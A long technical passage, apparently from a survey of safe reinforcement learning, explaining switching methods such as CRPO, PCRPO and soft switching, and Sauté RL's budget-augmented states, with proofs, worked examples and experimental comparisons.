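The idea dates from the 1960s. Lan and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, trace it to a method by Boris Polyak, which *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (2021) dates to 1967. Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, credit Naum Shor. The method minimizes a convex function f while keeping a second convex function g at or below zero. Each step lowers f if g is at or below a small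 tolerance at the current point, and lowers g otherwise. About 1/ε² steps are enough to bring f within ε of its best value with g no higher than ε.

Polyak's method needs exact values and gradients. Lan and Zhou's version, cooperative stochastic approximation, works with random samples and returns a weighted average of the points that passed the test. It still needs only about 1/ε² steps, but it handles only one constraint and assumes both functions are convex.

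Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, extended the idea to CMDPs, which can have several constraints and are not convex in the policy's parameters. Their algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), repeats the following steps T times:

1. Estimate the value of each action under the current policy π_t, separately for the reward and for every cost.
2. Average these values over the starting states and the policy's actions to estimate each expected cost.
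3. Compare each estimated cost with its limit plus a tolerance, dᵢ + η.
4. If all the estimates pass, store π_t and take one step to raise the reward.
5. If any estimate fails, pick one of the failing costs and take one step to lower it, ignoring the reward and the other costs.

At the end, CRPO returns one of the stored policies, chosen uniformly at random. Averaging parameters, as Lan and Zhou do, would be unreliable here because the average of two good neural networks can perform badly.

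Each step can use any standard policy-gradient algorithm, such as TRPO or PPO. Training can start from an infeasible policy, because CRPO takes cost steps until no estimated cost exceeds its limit by more than the tolerance. If no policy can meet this condition, as in the Brussels house with a small tolerance, every update is a cost step and CRPO has no policy to return.

CRPO may choose any violated constraint for a cost step. *Mirror Descent Methods for Quasar Convex Optimization Problems With Non-Smooth Inequality Constraints* (2026) uses a similar freedom to save computation when there are many constraints, because a step to correct one violation does not require evaluating all the others.

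### The guarantee for finite problems

Xu and colleagues first analyze problems with finitely many states and actions. The policy has one parameter for each state-action pair, and a softmax turns them into action probabilities. The updates follow the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects those probabilities. In this setting, a reward step multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A cost step uses a factor that shrinks exponentially with the action's estimated cost, so high-cost actions become less likely.

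The theorem sets both the step size and η in proportion to 1/√T. With high probability, the returned policy π_out then satisfies

J(π_best) − E[J(π_out)] ≤ K √(|S||A|) / [(1 − γ)^1.5 √T]

E[J_Cᵢ(π_out)] − dᵢ ≤ K √(|S||A|) / [(1 − γ)^1.5 √T].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, K is a constant that can differ between the two lines, and the expectation is over the random choice among stored policies. The starting policy can be arbitrary. According to Xu and colleagues, this was the first proof that a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm without multipliers converges to the global optimum.

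Both errors fall below ε after about ε⁻² updates. Each update needs about ε⁻² learning steps to estimate the action values accurately enough, for a total of about ε⁻⁴.

The proof's constants are large. On a 6-by-6 grid with four actions, γ = 0.7, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, and a starting policy that chooses every action equally often, the discounted cost can be at most about 3.3. The formula for the tolerance η gives about 1,225/√T, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 150 million updates.

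A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network of width m. Its bounds contain the same 1/√T term plus an error proportional to m^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. Halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues compare their 1/√T rate for constraint violation with the T^(−1/4) rate of an earlier primal-dual algorithm, though newer primal-dual analyses have narrowed this gap.

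### Two cases in the proof

The proof measures progress by the average divergence D_t from the best feasible policy π_best to the current policy. With one constraint and exact estimates, it shows that

α [J(π_best) − J(π_t)] ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + α²C  (reward step)

α [J_C(π_t) − J_C(π_best)] ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + α²C  (cost step),

where α is the step size and C is a constant. If the current policy earns much less than π_best, a reward step brings it closer to π_best. If it costs much more, a cost step does. Both kinds of step therefore move the policy toward the same target, and alternating between them does not cancel the progress.

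CRPO takes a cost step only if the policy's cost exceeds the limit by more than η, so the left side of the second line is at least αη. Adding the inequalities over all T updates gives

α × (sum of the reward gaps at the stored policies) + αη × (number of cost steps) ≤ D_0 + α²CT.

The right side stays bounded as T grows because α is proportional to 1/√T. Xu and colleagues choose η large enough that T/2 cost steps alone would exceed it. This leaves two cases:

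- **The reward gaps add up to more than zero.** There must then be fewer than T/2 cost steps, so more than half the policies are in the stored set. Dividing the bound by their number gives an average gap of order 1/√T.
- **The reward gaps add up to zero or less.** The stored policies then earn at least as much as π_best on average, so a random choice among them does too.

The second case is possible because stored policies may exceed the limit by up to η, and allowing more cost can allow a higher reward. The test ensures that every stored policy has an estimated cost of at most d + η, so the returned policy exceeds the limit by at most η plus the estimation error.

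The theorem thus applies only to the policy that CRPO returns. The policies that failed the test also acted in the environment, and the theorem does not bound how many there are or how far they exceed the cost limit.

With one constraint, however, the summed inequality limits the total violation. By strong duality, a policy that exceeds the limit by η can earn at most λ*η more than π_best, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The reward gaps of the stored policies therefore add up to at least −λ*ηT, which is of order √T. The total excess cost of the failing policies and the strong regret are then both at most of order √T. The average violation per update goes to zero, but the total can keep growing, and individual iterates can still violate the limit late in training.

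### Switching in the ten-step example

In the ten-step example, the reward and the cost both equal x, and the limit is 2. With a step size of 0.1 and η = 0, a policy that starts at x = 0 reaches x = 2.0 after 20 reward steps. Its cost equals the limit, so it passes the test, and another reward step moves x to 2.1. The cost now exceeds the limit, so a cost step returns x to 2.0. From then on, x alternates between 2.0 and 2.1.

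Every second policy therefore violates the limit, about the same share as with the learned multiplier. But the violations are much smaller, never exceeding one step of 0.1, whereas the primal-dual run reached x = 3.00. Over 63 updates, the violations under switching add up to about 3 risky actions, compared with 20 for the learned multiplier.

Xu and colleagues argue that a learned multiplier is also slow to fall once the constraint is satisfied, which is why the primal-dual run dropped to x = 1.00 after its overshoot. CRPO returns to reward steps after a single estimate that satisfies the constraint.

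The theorem does not cover η = 0, because cost steps would then add nothing to the left side of the summed inequality, and the proof could not rule out a run made up almost entirely of cost steps. The example is simple enough that such a run does not occur.

Choosing the final policy at random also lowers the expected reward if training is short. After 100 updates, the stored set contains 60 policies, 20 of which come from the initial climb and earn less than 2, so a randomly chosen policy earns 1.65 on average. After 1,000 updates, the average is 1.96.

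### The multiplier as a frequency

Once x alternates between 2.0 and 2.1, CRPO takes one cost step for every reward step. This ratio equals the optimal multiplier, which is 1 in this problem. If each risky action earned 3 instead of 1, the optimal multiplier would be 3. A reward step would then raise x by 0.3 and a cost step would lower it by 0.1, so CRPO would need three cost steps to undo each reward step. x would cycle through 2.0, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1.

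Switching therefore still weighs cost against reward, but through how often it takes each kind of step instead of through a stored multiplier. Upadhyay and colleagues explain this informally by comparing switching to random sampling. If an algorithm took a reward step with probability 1/(1 + λ*) and a cost step with probability λ*/(1 + λ*), its average step would point in the direction of the Lagrangian gradient at λ*.

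Bayandina, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2017), in *Mirror Descent and Convex Optimization Problems With Non-Smooth Inequality Constraints*, prove a precise version for convex problems. They estimate the multiplier as

λ̂ = (sum of the step sizes of all cost steps) / (sum of the step sizes of all reward steps).

With this λ̂, they show that the averaged solution is within ε of the Lagrangian's lower bound on the best possible value. The weighting by step size matters when the algorithm rescales its steps, as TRPO does, because a plain count of the steps can then differ from the multiplier.

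The frequency of cost steps also determines how often the policy violates the limit. With exact estimates and η = 0, every cost step starts from a violating policy, so the share of violating policies is λ*/(1 + λ*), which is one half when λ* = 1 and three quarters when λ* = 3. Switching therefore violates the limit most often in problems where the constraint reduces reward the most. Smaller steps make these violations smaller but not less frequent.

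### Aiming below the limit

A lower threshold can keep every policy feasible. If CRPO switches to cost steps when x exceeds 1.9 instead of 2.0, x alternates between 1.9 and 2.0. The threshold must lie below the limit by at least the most that one reward step can add to the cost.

C-TRPO's recovery rule, which continues cost steps until the cost falls to 80 percent of the limit (1.6 here), also reduces violations. The table compares these rules after the initial climb. The row for η = 0.5 uses the tolerance from the CRPO experiments.

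| Rule | Values of x | Policies over the limit | Average x |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost steps above 2.0 (η = 0) | 2.0 and 2.1 | 1 in 2 | 2.05 |
| cost steps above 2.5 (η = 0.5) | 2.5 and 2.6 | all | 2.55 |
| cost steps above 1.9 | 1.9 and 2.0 | none | 1.95 |
| cost steps from above 2.0 down to 1.6 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1 in 10 | 1.85 |
| learned multiplier | 1.0 to 3.0 | 31 in 63 | 2.00 |

With a threshold of 1.9, the average reward is 1.95, the same as for IPO with t = 20.

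The theorem's positive tolerance η has the opposite effect, because it lets policies settle above the limit d. A user can compensate by running CRPO with a limit of d − η, so that stored policies satisfy the real limit when the estimates are exact. Policies that fail the test can still exceed the real limit during training, unless the user lowers CRPO's limit further.

### CartPole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two standard control problems, each with two constraints. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in any of five narrow strips of the track, and the other counts the steps on which the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm up to a given height in episodes of 500 steps. Each cost penalizes applying torque while one of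 the links swings in a prohibited direction.

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with an ordinary primal-dual method, using TRPO updates for both, and averaged the results over ten seeds. CRPO used η = 0.5. The primal-dual method's multiplier started at zero, and they tuned the multiplier's step size separately for each task. The best value was 0.005 for CartPole and 0.0005 for Acrobot.

CRPO's costs fell below the limits much sooner than the primal-dual method's and then followed the limits almost exactly. The primal-dual method also ended with policies that met the constraints, but it enforced them too strictly or too weakly during training and earned less reward. When Xu and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 10 on Acrobot, CRPO's learning curves hardly changed. Changing η shifts the switching threshold by the same amount, so a tolerance of 10 was presumably small compared with the costs in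 that task.

The results support the claim that switching responds faster than a plain learned multiplier. The baselines did not include the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, which already existed, so the results don't show whether switching responds faster than that too. It is also hard to judge individual policies from the learning curves. In the ten-step example, averaging runs that alternate between 2.0 and 2.1 at different times would give an almost flat line near 2.05, even though half the policies in every run violate the limit. Xu and colleagues did not report total violations during training.

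### Noise in the switching decision

CRPO uses the cost estimate only to choose between a reward step and a cost step. An error in the estimate therefore matters only if it changes that choice, and then it causes just one wrong step. This makes switching less sensitive to noise than a log barrier.

Suppose that in the ten-step example CRPO estimates each cost from 100 episodes, with a standard error of about 0.13. At x = 2.1, about 23 percent of batches would pass the test by chance, and CRPO would then take a second reward step in a row. In the long run, x would stay between 1.8 and 2.2 more than 99 percent of the time, and about a third of the policies would exceed the limit.

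Noise can also shift the policy's average cost. With very small steps, the policy settles where the proportions of passing and failing batches balance the reward and cost gradients. If the optimal multiplier is 1, half the batches pass at that point, which is close to the limit. If the multiplier is 3, only a quarter should pass, so the policy settles about two thirds of a standard error above the limit, near x = 2.09. Constraints that greatly reduce reward therefore need larger batches or a lower threshold.

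A biased estimate is harder to correct because larger batches do not remove the bias. *SPiDR* (2025), which studies safe transfer from simulation to real robots, combines CRPO with the off-policy algorithm SAC and checks an estimate of the constraint before each gradient step. If that estimate is consistently too low, CRPO will keep taking reward steps after the real cost has passed the limit.

### When reward and cost gradients conflict

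A reward step often raises the cost, and the following cost step often lowers the reward. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CRPO wastes samples on this back-and-forth near the limit. Their method, PCRPO, adds a third kind of step that uses both the reward and cost gradients.

PCRPO sets up a band around the limit, from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, where h⁻ is negative or zero and h⁺ is positive or zero. Below the band it takes reward steps, and above it takes cost steps. Inside the band, it combines the reward gradient g_r with g_c, the direction that lowers the cost. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, PCRPO averages them. If it is larger, the two conflict, and PCRPO first removes from each the part that opposes the other:

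g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) g_c

g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

It then moves along the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺.

For example, a policy might have two parameters, with g_r = (2, 1) and g_c = (−1, 0). Only the first parameter affects the cost, so the policy could gain reward safely by raising the second. The projections are g_r⁺ = (0, 1) and g_c⁺ = (−0.2, 0.4), and their average is (−0.1, 0.7). This step raises the reward and slightly lowers the cost.

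CRPO makes the same kind of progress as PCRPO, but more slowly. Starting at the limit, a reward step raises the first parameter by 2 units and the second by 1. Two cost steps then return the first parameter to its starting value, so after three updates the second parameter has risen by 1 unit. The first two updates produce infeasible policies, and the third returns the policy to the limit. PCRPO would raise the second parameter by 2.1 units in three updates without leaving the feasible region.

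The combined step generally improves both quantities unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which makes both projections zero. The gradients are always opposed in the ten-step example, which has only one parameter. With a band from 1.75 to 2.25, x climbs to 1.8, inside the band, and stops. The steps no longer alternate, but the final reward is 10 percent below the maximum the constraint allows.

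The same can happen with many parameters. If the constraint is active at the best feasible policy, the reward gradient and the cost-lowering direction are exactly opposed there. They are also opposed at the best policies for slightly different cost limits. PCRPO can stop at any of these policies that lies inside the band. Its convergence guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the angle between the two directions is below 180 degrees.

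The experiments fit this explanation. On a walking task with a fixed band of 20 on either side of the limit, Gu and colleagues report that the cost converged to the band's boundary. When they gradually shrank the band to zero, the cost converged to the limit, and the reward remained good.

Gu and colleagues also found that PCRPO achieved higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on two tasks, one in which a robot walks and one in which a humanoid robot stands up. However, the researchers began to optimize safety only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration, so these results do not show whether PCRPO reduces violations from the start of training. In OmniSafe's hopping task, PCRPO earned more reward than three other constrained algorithms and stayed safe, while PPO with a learned multiplier did not reliably meet the limit.

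*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) builds on PCRPO's three kinds of step. Its method, ESPO, also adjusts the number of samples per update according to how strongly the gradients conflict. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes CRPO's oscillation as the motive for PCRPO's softer switching.

### Replacing the switch with a gradual transition

Upadhyay and colleagues study this oscillation. The update direction changes abruptly at the threshold, so the policy cannot settle there. They show that this abrupt change also prevents switching from converging faster when the functions are smooth. Gradient descent on a smooth convex problem needs about 1/ε steps, but their bound for switching remains at 1/ε².

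Their alternative, soft switching, mixes the two gradients at every update. In the notation used here, the step is

A soft switching rule combines the reward step and the cost step in a single update. It moves the policy parameters along (1 − σ) ∇J − σ ∇J_C, where J is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost, and σ = 1 + β (J_C − d − η), clipped to [0, 1]. Here d is the cost limit, η is the tolerance, and β > 0 controls how sharply the rule switches. The update is a pure cost step when J_C is at least d + η, a pure reward step when J_C is at most d + η − 1/β, and a weighted combination in between.

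The weight σ on the cost rises from 0 to 1 over a strip of width 1/β just below the threshold, so a larger β gives a sharper switch.

In the ten-step example with η = 0 and β = 5, the strip runs from 1.8 to 2.0. With a step size of 0.1, x climbs to 1.9, where σ is one half, and stays there. With β = 20, the strip is narrower than one step, so x skips over it and alternates between 1.9 and 2.0.

Whether x settles depends on the product of β and the step size. In this example, it settles for β below 10 and alternates forever above that. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a different smooth switch. In its one-dimensional example, the oscillation dies out when a scaled step size is at most 2 and otherwise becomes a permanent two-step cycle.

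Soft switching turns out to be closely related to the log barrier. Its implied multiplier is σ/(1 − σ). With η = 0 and slack s inside the strip, this equals

1/(βs) − 1,

which is the implied multiplier of a log barrier with weight μ = 1/β, minus 1. Soft switching therefore also keeps the policy slightly below the limit and gives up some reward. But its update remains well defined outside the limit, where it becomes a pure cost step, and it never becomes longer than the longer of the two gradients.

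Upadhyay and colleagues prove that soft switching converges for convex problems, but their error bound is twice the bound for hard switching after the same number of steps. In their experiments on random quadratic problems with ten variables, soft switching converged faster and more smoothly, because hard switching needed a smaller step size to avoid large oscillations. They use exact gradients in both the proofs and the experiments, and leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

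## Putting the remaining cost budget into the agent's state

Soft switching, like the barrier methods, limits a policy's expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep every episode within it. The method, whose name is short for "safety augmented", gives the agent one extra input, the unused part of its cost limit. If the agent exceeds the limit, it receives a penalty instead of its reward. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the agent, without a learned multiplier.

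Sootla and colleagues state plainly that Sauté RL does not address violations during training. Its guarantee concerns the finished policy.

### A limit on every episode

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the almost-sure constraint as

P( Σ γᵗ c_t ≤ d ) = 1,

where P is the probability over all episodes that the policy can produce. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough.

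In the ten-step example, a policy that cannot track how many risky actions it has taken must take each one with a fixed probability. With a probability of 0.2, it meets the limit of 2 on average but exceeds 2 in about 32 percent of episodes.

Lowering the probability of taking each risk makes violations rarer but greatly reduces the reward. To exceed the limit in only 1 percent of episodes, the policy must take each risk with probability 0.0475, and its expected reward falls from 2 to about 0.48. Any positive probability leaves some chance of three risky actions, so the only policy of this kind that satisfies the almost-sure constraint never takes a risk and earns no reward. A policy that conditions on its remaining budget can take exactly two risks in every episode and earn a reward of 2.

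A policy given the step number could do the same by taking its risks on the first two steps, but only because the costs are predictable. Suppose that a risky action still earns 1 but incurs a cost of 1 only half the time. A policy given only the step number can take two risky actions, since both might incur the cost, so it earns 2. A policy given its remaining budget can continue until it has incurred the cost twice, an average of 3.98 risky actions in ten steps. A limit of 2 on the average cost would allow four, so in this case the stricter constraint reduces the reward only slightly.

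McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policies that ignore past costs can be arbitrarily far from optimal under an anytime constraint, even with one state, two actions and two steps. They also show that an optimal policy never needs to randomize, whereas optimal policies under expected-cost constraints often do.

### Tracking the unspent budget

Sauté RL requires costs that are never negative, so the running total never falls. The total is therefore within the limit at the end of an episode exactly when it is within the limit at every step. This turns one constraint on the final total into a constraint at each step, which the agent can check as it goes.

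Without discounting, the unspent budget z starts at the limit and falls with each cost:

z_0 = d

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

The constraint is now z_t ≥ 0 at every step. The new value of z depends only on its old value and the latest cost, so the pair (s_t, z_t) is enough to predict the next pair. This is the Markov property that standard reinforcement learning relies on.

If costs can be negative, limiting the running total at every step is stricter than limiting only the final total. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose net fuel use over a route, counting refills, is less than its tank holds, but which might still run out before the first filling station. They therefore impose the limit at every step and call it an anytime constraint.

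With discounting, a cost at step t uses up only γᵗ c_t of the original budget. Subtracting this amount would make the update depend on the step number. Sootla and colleagues avoid that by dividing the remaining budget by γᵗ, which gives

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ.

For example, with γ = 0.9 and d = 2, a cost of 1 on the first step leaves z = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A cost of 1/0.9 on the second step is discounted to 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1, which is what remains of the original budget.

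The published code also divides costs by the limit, so that the budget starts at 1:

z_0 = 1

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t/d) / γ.

In all their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor for Sauté's safety costs to 1. The normalized remaining budget then stays between 0 and 1 until the agent exceeds the cost limit, d. Because normalizing divides by d, it does not work with a limit of zero, such as the one in the Brussels heat-pump study.

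### A penalty for overspending

Sootla and colleagues minimize a task cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. In terms of reward, their change is

r̃_t = r_t if z_t ≥ 0

r̃_t = −n if z_t < 0,

where n is a constant that the user chooses. Once z is negative it cannot recover, so the agent receives −n on every remaining step.

The method changes only the environment. A small program called a wrapper sits between the agent and the simulator and resets the budget at the start of each episode. After each action, the wrapper updates z, adds z to the agent's observation and adjusts the reward. Sootla and colleagues used this wrapper with PPO, TRPO and SAC, and with two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and PETS. The OmniSafe library includes PPO and TRPO versions.

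In the ten-step example, z can be 2, 1 or 0 before the agent exceeds its budget. A third risky action makes z negative, so the agent receives −n for that step and every later one, while the safe action would have earned 0. Any positive n therefore makes two risky actions the best choice.

This assumes that the wrapper checks z after each action. In the formula, the check comes before the action. The order makes no difference in the theory, where episodes never end, but in an episode with a fixed end, checking beforehand would let the agent exceed the budget on the last step without a penalty.

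### What the theorems guarantee

The ideal version of Sauté RL has an infinite penalty. No algorithm can train with infinite rewards, so the theory uses three steps to connect this version to one with a finite penalty n.

For any finite n, the wrapped problem satisfies a Bellman equation, in which the best value attainable from a state equals the best combination of immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Standard algorithms for learning value functions rely on this equation, which also implies that an optimal policy needs only the current state and z, not the full history. The proof assumes bounded task costs, a closed and bounded action set, and transition probabilities that change continuously with the state and action.

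As n grows, the optimal values of these finite problems converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem. Sootla and colleagues warn that in some settings the policies for large n may still fail to approximate the almost-surely safe policy.

If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected task cost, that policy also solves the almost-sure problem. Any positive probability of overspending would make the expected task cost infinite, so a policy with a finite expected task cost stays within budget almost surely. Both problems have the same objective for such policies, so a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.

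The difference between a large penalty n and an infinite one matters when overspending is unlikely. Suppose the agent has z = 0 on the last step, and a risky action earns a reward of 1 but has probability q of incurring a cost of 1. The risk is worth taking if (1 − q) − qn > 0, or n < (1 − q)/q. To prevent it, n must exceed 1 for q = 0.5, 99 for q = 0.01 and 999 for q = 0.001. This threshold grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite n works for every q.

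### When no policy can keep the limit

The last theorem does not apply if every policy has some chance of exceeding the cost limit, as in the Brussels house, where the limit is zero. Every policy then has an infinite expected penalty, so good and bad policies score the same in the infinite-penalty problem. With a finite n, training still produces a policy, but the user cannot tell from the training objective that no policy is almost surely safe.

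Random disturbances can cause the same problem. Sootla and colleagues give Gaussian noise as an example that satisfies their continuity assumption, but this noise is unbounded, so it may push a robot into a costly area whatever the robot does. An almost-sure limit, unlike an average one, cannot tolerate such rare events if they use up the budget. In their Safety Gym experiments, Sootla and colleagues used fixed hazards instead of the usual randomly placed ones to avoid unsolvable problems.

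### Violations during training

An agent trained with Sauté RL learns to stay within its cost budget by exceeding it during training. The penalty affects the value function only after some episodes have reached a negative z, or after the algorithm has generalized from similar states. Until then, including z in the state does not help the policy stay within the limit. In the ten-step example, an untrained policy that picks each action with equal probability exceeds the limit in 94.5 percent of episodes.

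Sootla and colleagues call constraint violations during training a major open problem in safe reinforcement learning and suggest combining Sauté RL with methods that address them. They report that their algorithms reached an almost-surely safe policy on the pendulum task after 200 episodes. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the harder problem of satisfying almost-sure constraints during training as well. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a follow-up to Sauté, schedules the budget to reduce violations while the agent learns.

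The remaining budget can also restrict which actions the agent tries, if the agent knows each action's possible costs in advance. McMahan and Zhu remove every action whose largest possible cost would exceed the remaining budget. In the ten-step example, this would remove the risky action at z = 0, so even an untrained agent would stay within the limit. But unless a zero-cost action always exists, the agent can reach a state where every available action could exceed the remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu leave learning without any violations as an open question.

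### Tests on pendulums, a robot arm and Safety Gym

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested the resulting policies on 100 episodes per seed, or 25 for PETS. They reported the full spread of episode costs because the average can be within the limit even when some episodes exceed it, which an almost-sure constraint does not allow.

On the pendulum task, the agent swings a pole upright and incurs a cost for time spent in a range of angles near the top, with a budget of 30. After 300 rounds of training, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC never exceeded the budget in the test episodes. CPO and the versions with a learned multiplier exceeded it in some. Sauté SAC had the best overall results. Sauté also kept MBPO and PETS within the budget, although both lost some task performance.

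The double-pendulum task, with a cost budget of 40, showed how a policy can exploit a limit on average cost. TRPO with a learned multiplier and CPO performed the task well from some starting positions and kept costs low from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the costs of individual episodes varied widely. Sauté TRPO could not offset high costs in one episode with low costs in another, and it achieved the best overall performance.

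In the other tasks, a robot arm had to avoid an unsafe region, with a budget of 10, and two Safety Gym robots had to reach a goal near a hazard, with a budget of 20. On the arm task, CPO and TRPO with a learned multiplier were again safe on average but not in every test episode. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes exceeded the budget. Most Sauté episodes there received as much reward as those of TRPO with a learned multiplier, but a few low-scoring ones reduced the average.

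Sootla and colleagues also compared costs in training episodes, this time including the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. Another baseline, CVaR, limits the average cost of the worst episodes. Each entry below gives the mean cost, then the cost that 99 percent of episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Robot arm, budget 10 | Point robot, budget 20 | Car robot, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
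| TRPO, no constraint | 18.15 / 19.36 | 16.18 / 55.08 | 19.88 / 68.02 |
| CPO | 9.95 / 13.18 | 17.92 / 58.04 | 16.75 / 73.00 |
| TRPO, learned multiplier | 6.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 55.05 | 16.65 / 64.07 |
| PID multiplier | 5.68 / 10.94 | 18.24 / 59.78 | 13.72 / 83.00 |
| CVaR with multiplier | 7.81 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 33.02 | 1.02 / 39.00 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.00 |

Sauté had by far the lowest extreme costs, and its task scores were only slightly lower. On the point robot, for example, it scored 2.77, compared with 2.96 for TRPO with a learned multiplier. But it still went over budget in some episodes. On the car robot, at most about 1 percent of episodes had any cost, yet the mean over all episodes was 0.22, so the costly episodes must have averaged at least about 22, which is over the budget.

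In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the multiplier methods, which limit average cost, had almost nothing to correct. The Safety Gym figures therefore do not show that these methods failed to keep average cost within a budget. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté's settings for Safety Gym but left the baselines at their defaults. On the double pendulum and the robot arm, they tuned TRPO with a learned multiplier and left Sauté at its defaults.

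A test of 100 episodes cannot establish that a policy stays within the budget with probability one. Even if the policy stays within the budget in all 100, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Changing the budget after training

The budget is an input to the policy, so a user can change it without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, although a few episodes exceeded the limit. Training with a random budget between 5 and 100 in each episode improved safety at both test budgets. To support different budgets, the normalized form must divide them all by the same reference budget. If each budget were divided by itself, every episode would start at z = 1 and the policy could not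 adapt to the budget.

Sootla and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. On the double pendulum, Sauté TRPO without the penalty behaved like ordinary TRPO. Without z in the state, it kept its costs far below the budget and performed the task much worse, because the policy could not adjust to the remaining budget and had to be cautious all the time. Removing z did little harm on the single pendulum. Every episode there started from nearly the same position, so the budget followed a similar course each time and the policy did not need z as an input.

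They then varied n on the double pendulum, with a budget of 40:

| Penalty n | Mean task return | Cost that 95% of episodes did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 39.45 |

Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers in both cost and task performance. Sootla and colleagues attribute these outliers to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs on each step lie between zero and one. In theory, n should be as large as possible, but in practice a very large penalty can obscure the differences between ordinary rewards.

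Even n = 0 worked fairly well because an agent that exceeded its budget still lost its positive rewards for the rest of the episode. This would fail in a task with negative rewards. If a robot receives −1 on every step until it reaches its goal, it can improve its return by exceeding the budget, because each later −1 is replaced with 0. The published code assumes a minimum reward of zero, and Sootla and colleagues set a different value where needed.

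### What replaces the multiplier

Like a learned multiplier, n determines how strongly the agent avoids costs, but the user fixes it before training, so it cannot lag behind the policy or oscillate. A fixed weight on cost has the same advantage, but in the ten-step example no fixed weight keeps the policy at two risky actions, while every positive n in Sauté does. The exact size of n matters less because Sauté does not penalize costs within the budget.

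The value function still shows how much reward an extra unit of budget is worth. In the ten-step example, the most reward the agent can collect with k steps left and a budget of z is the smaller of z and k. An extra unit of budget is therefore worth 1, the same as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, if the agent has enough steps left to use it, and 0 otherwise. The value function thus gives extra budget a separate value for every state and remaining budget, whereas a Lagrangian method uses one multiplier everywhere.

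Sauté RL removes the feedback loop between the policy and the multiplier, but the agent still needs time to learn from experience how valuable its remaining budget is.

### Larger states and several constraints

Each constraint adds one number to the state, which Sootla and colleagues note may require more training data than a Lagrangian method. In the ten-step example, z has three possible values within the limit, so five separate costs of the same kind would give up to 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Sootla and colleagues did not treat multiple constraints and expect difficulties in designing the penalty. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to several costs by putting a vector of budgets into the state. It does this for offline learning, where the agent learns from existing data instead of acting in the environment.

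McMahan and Zhu show that the almost-sure problem is hard even with a single constraint, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. At each step the agent is offered an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two or more constraints, merely finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

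The difficulty is that the costs can add up to many different totals. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on random knapsack problems with 15 steps, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rounding the costs down to a coarser grid made it possible to solve 100-step problems in about two seconds, but allowed the policy to exceed the budget by up to 10 percent.

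Running the rounded method with a smaller budget restores safety but can greatly reduce the reward. If the limit in the ten-step example drops from 2 to 1.99, an almost surely safe policy can take only one risky action instead of two. Under an average limit, the expected reward would fall only from 2 to 1.99.

### Budgets for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to language models. Each generated token, a word or part of a word, is an action. The state consists of the text so far and the remaining safety budget, and a separate model assigns costs to harmful text. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, generates several possible continuations, estimates which will finish within the budget, and keeps the best of those, all without retraining the language model.

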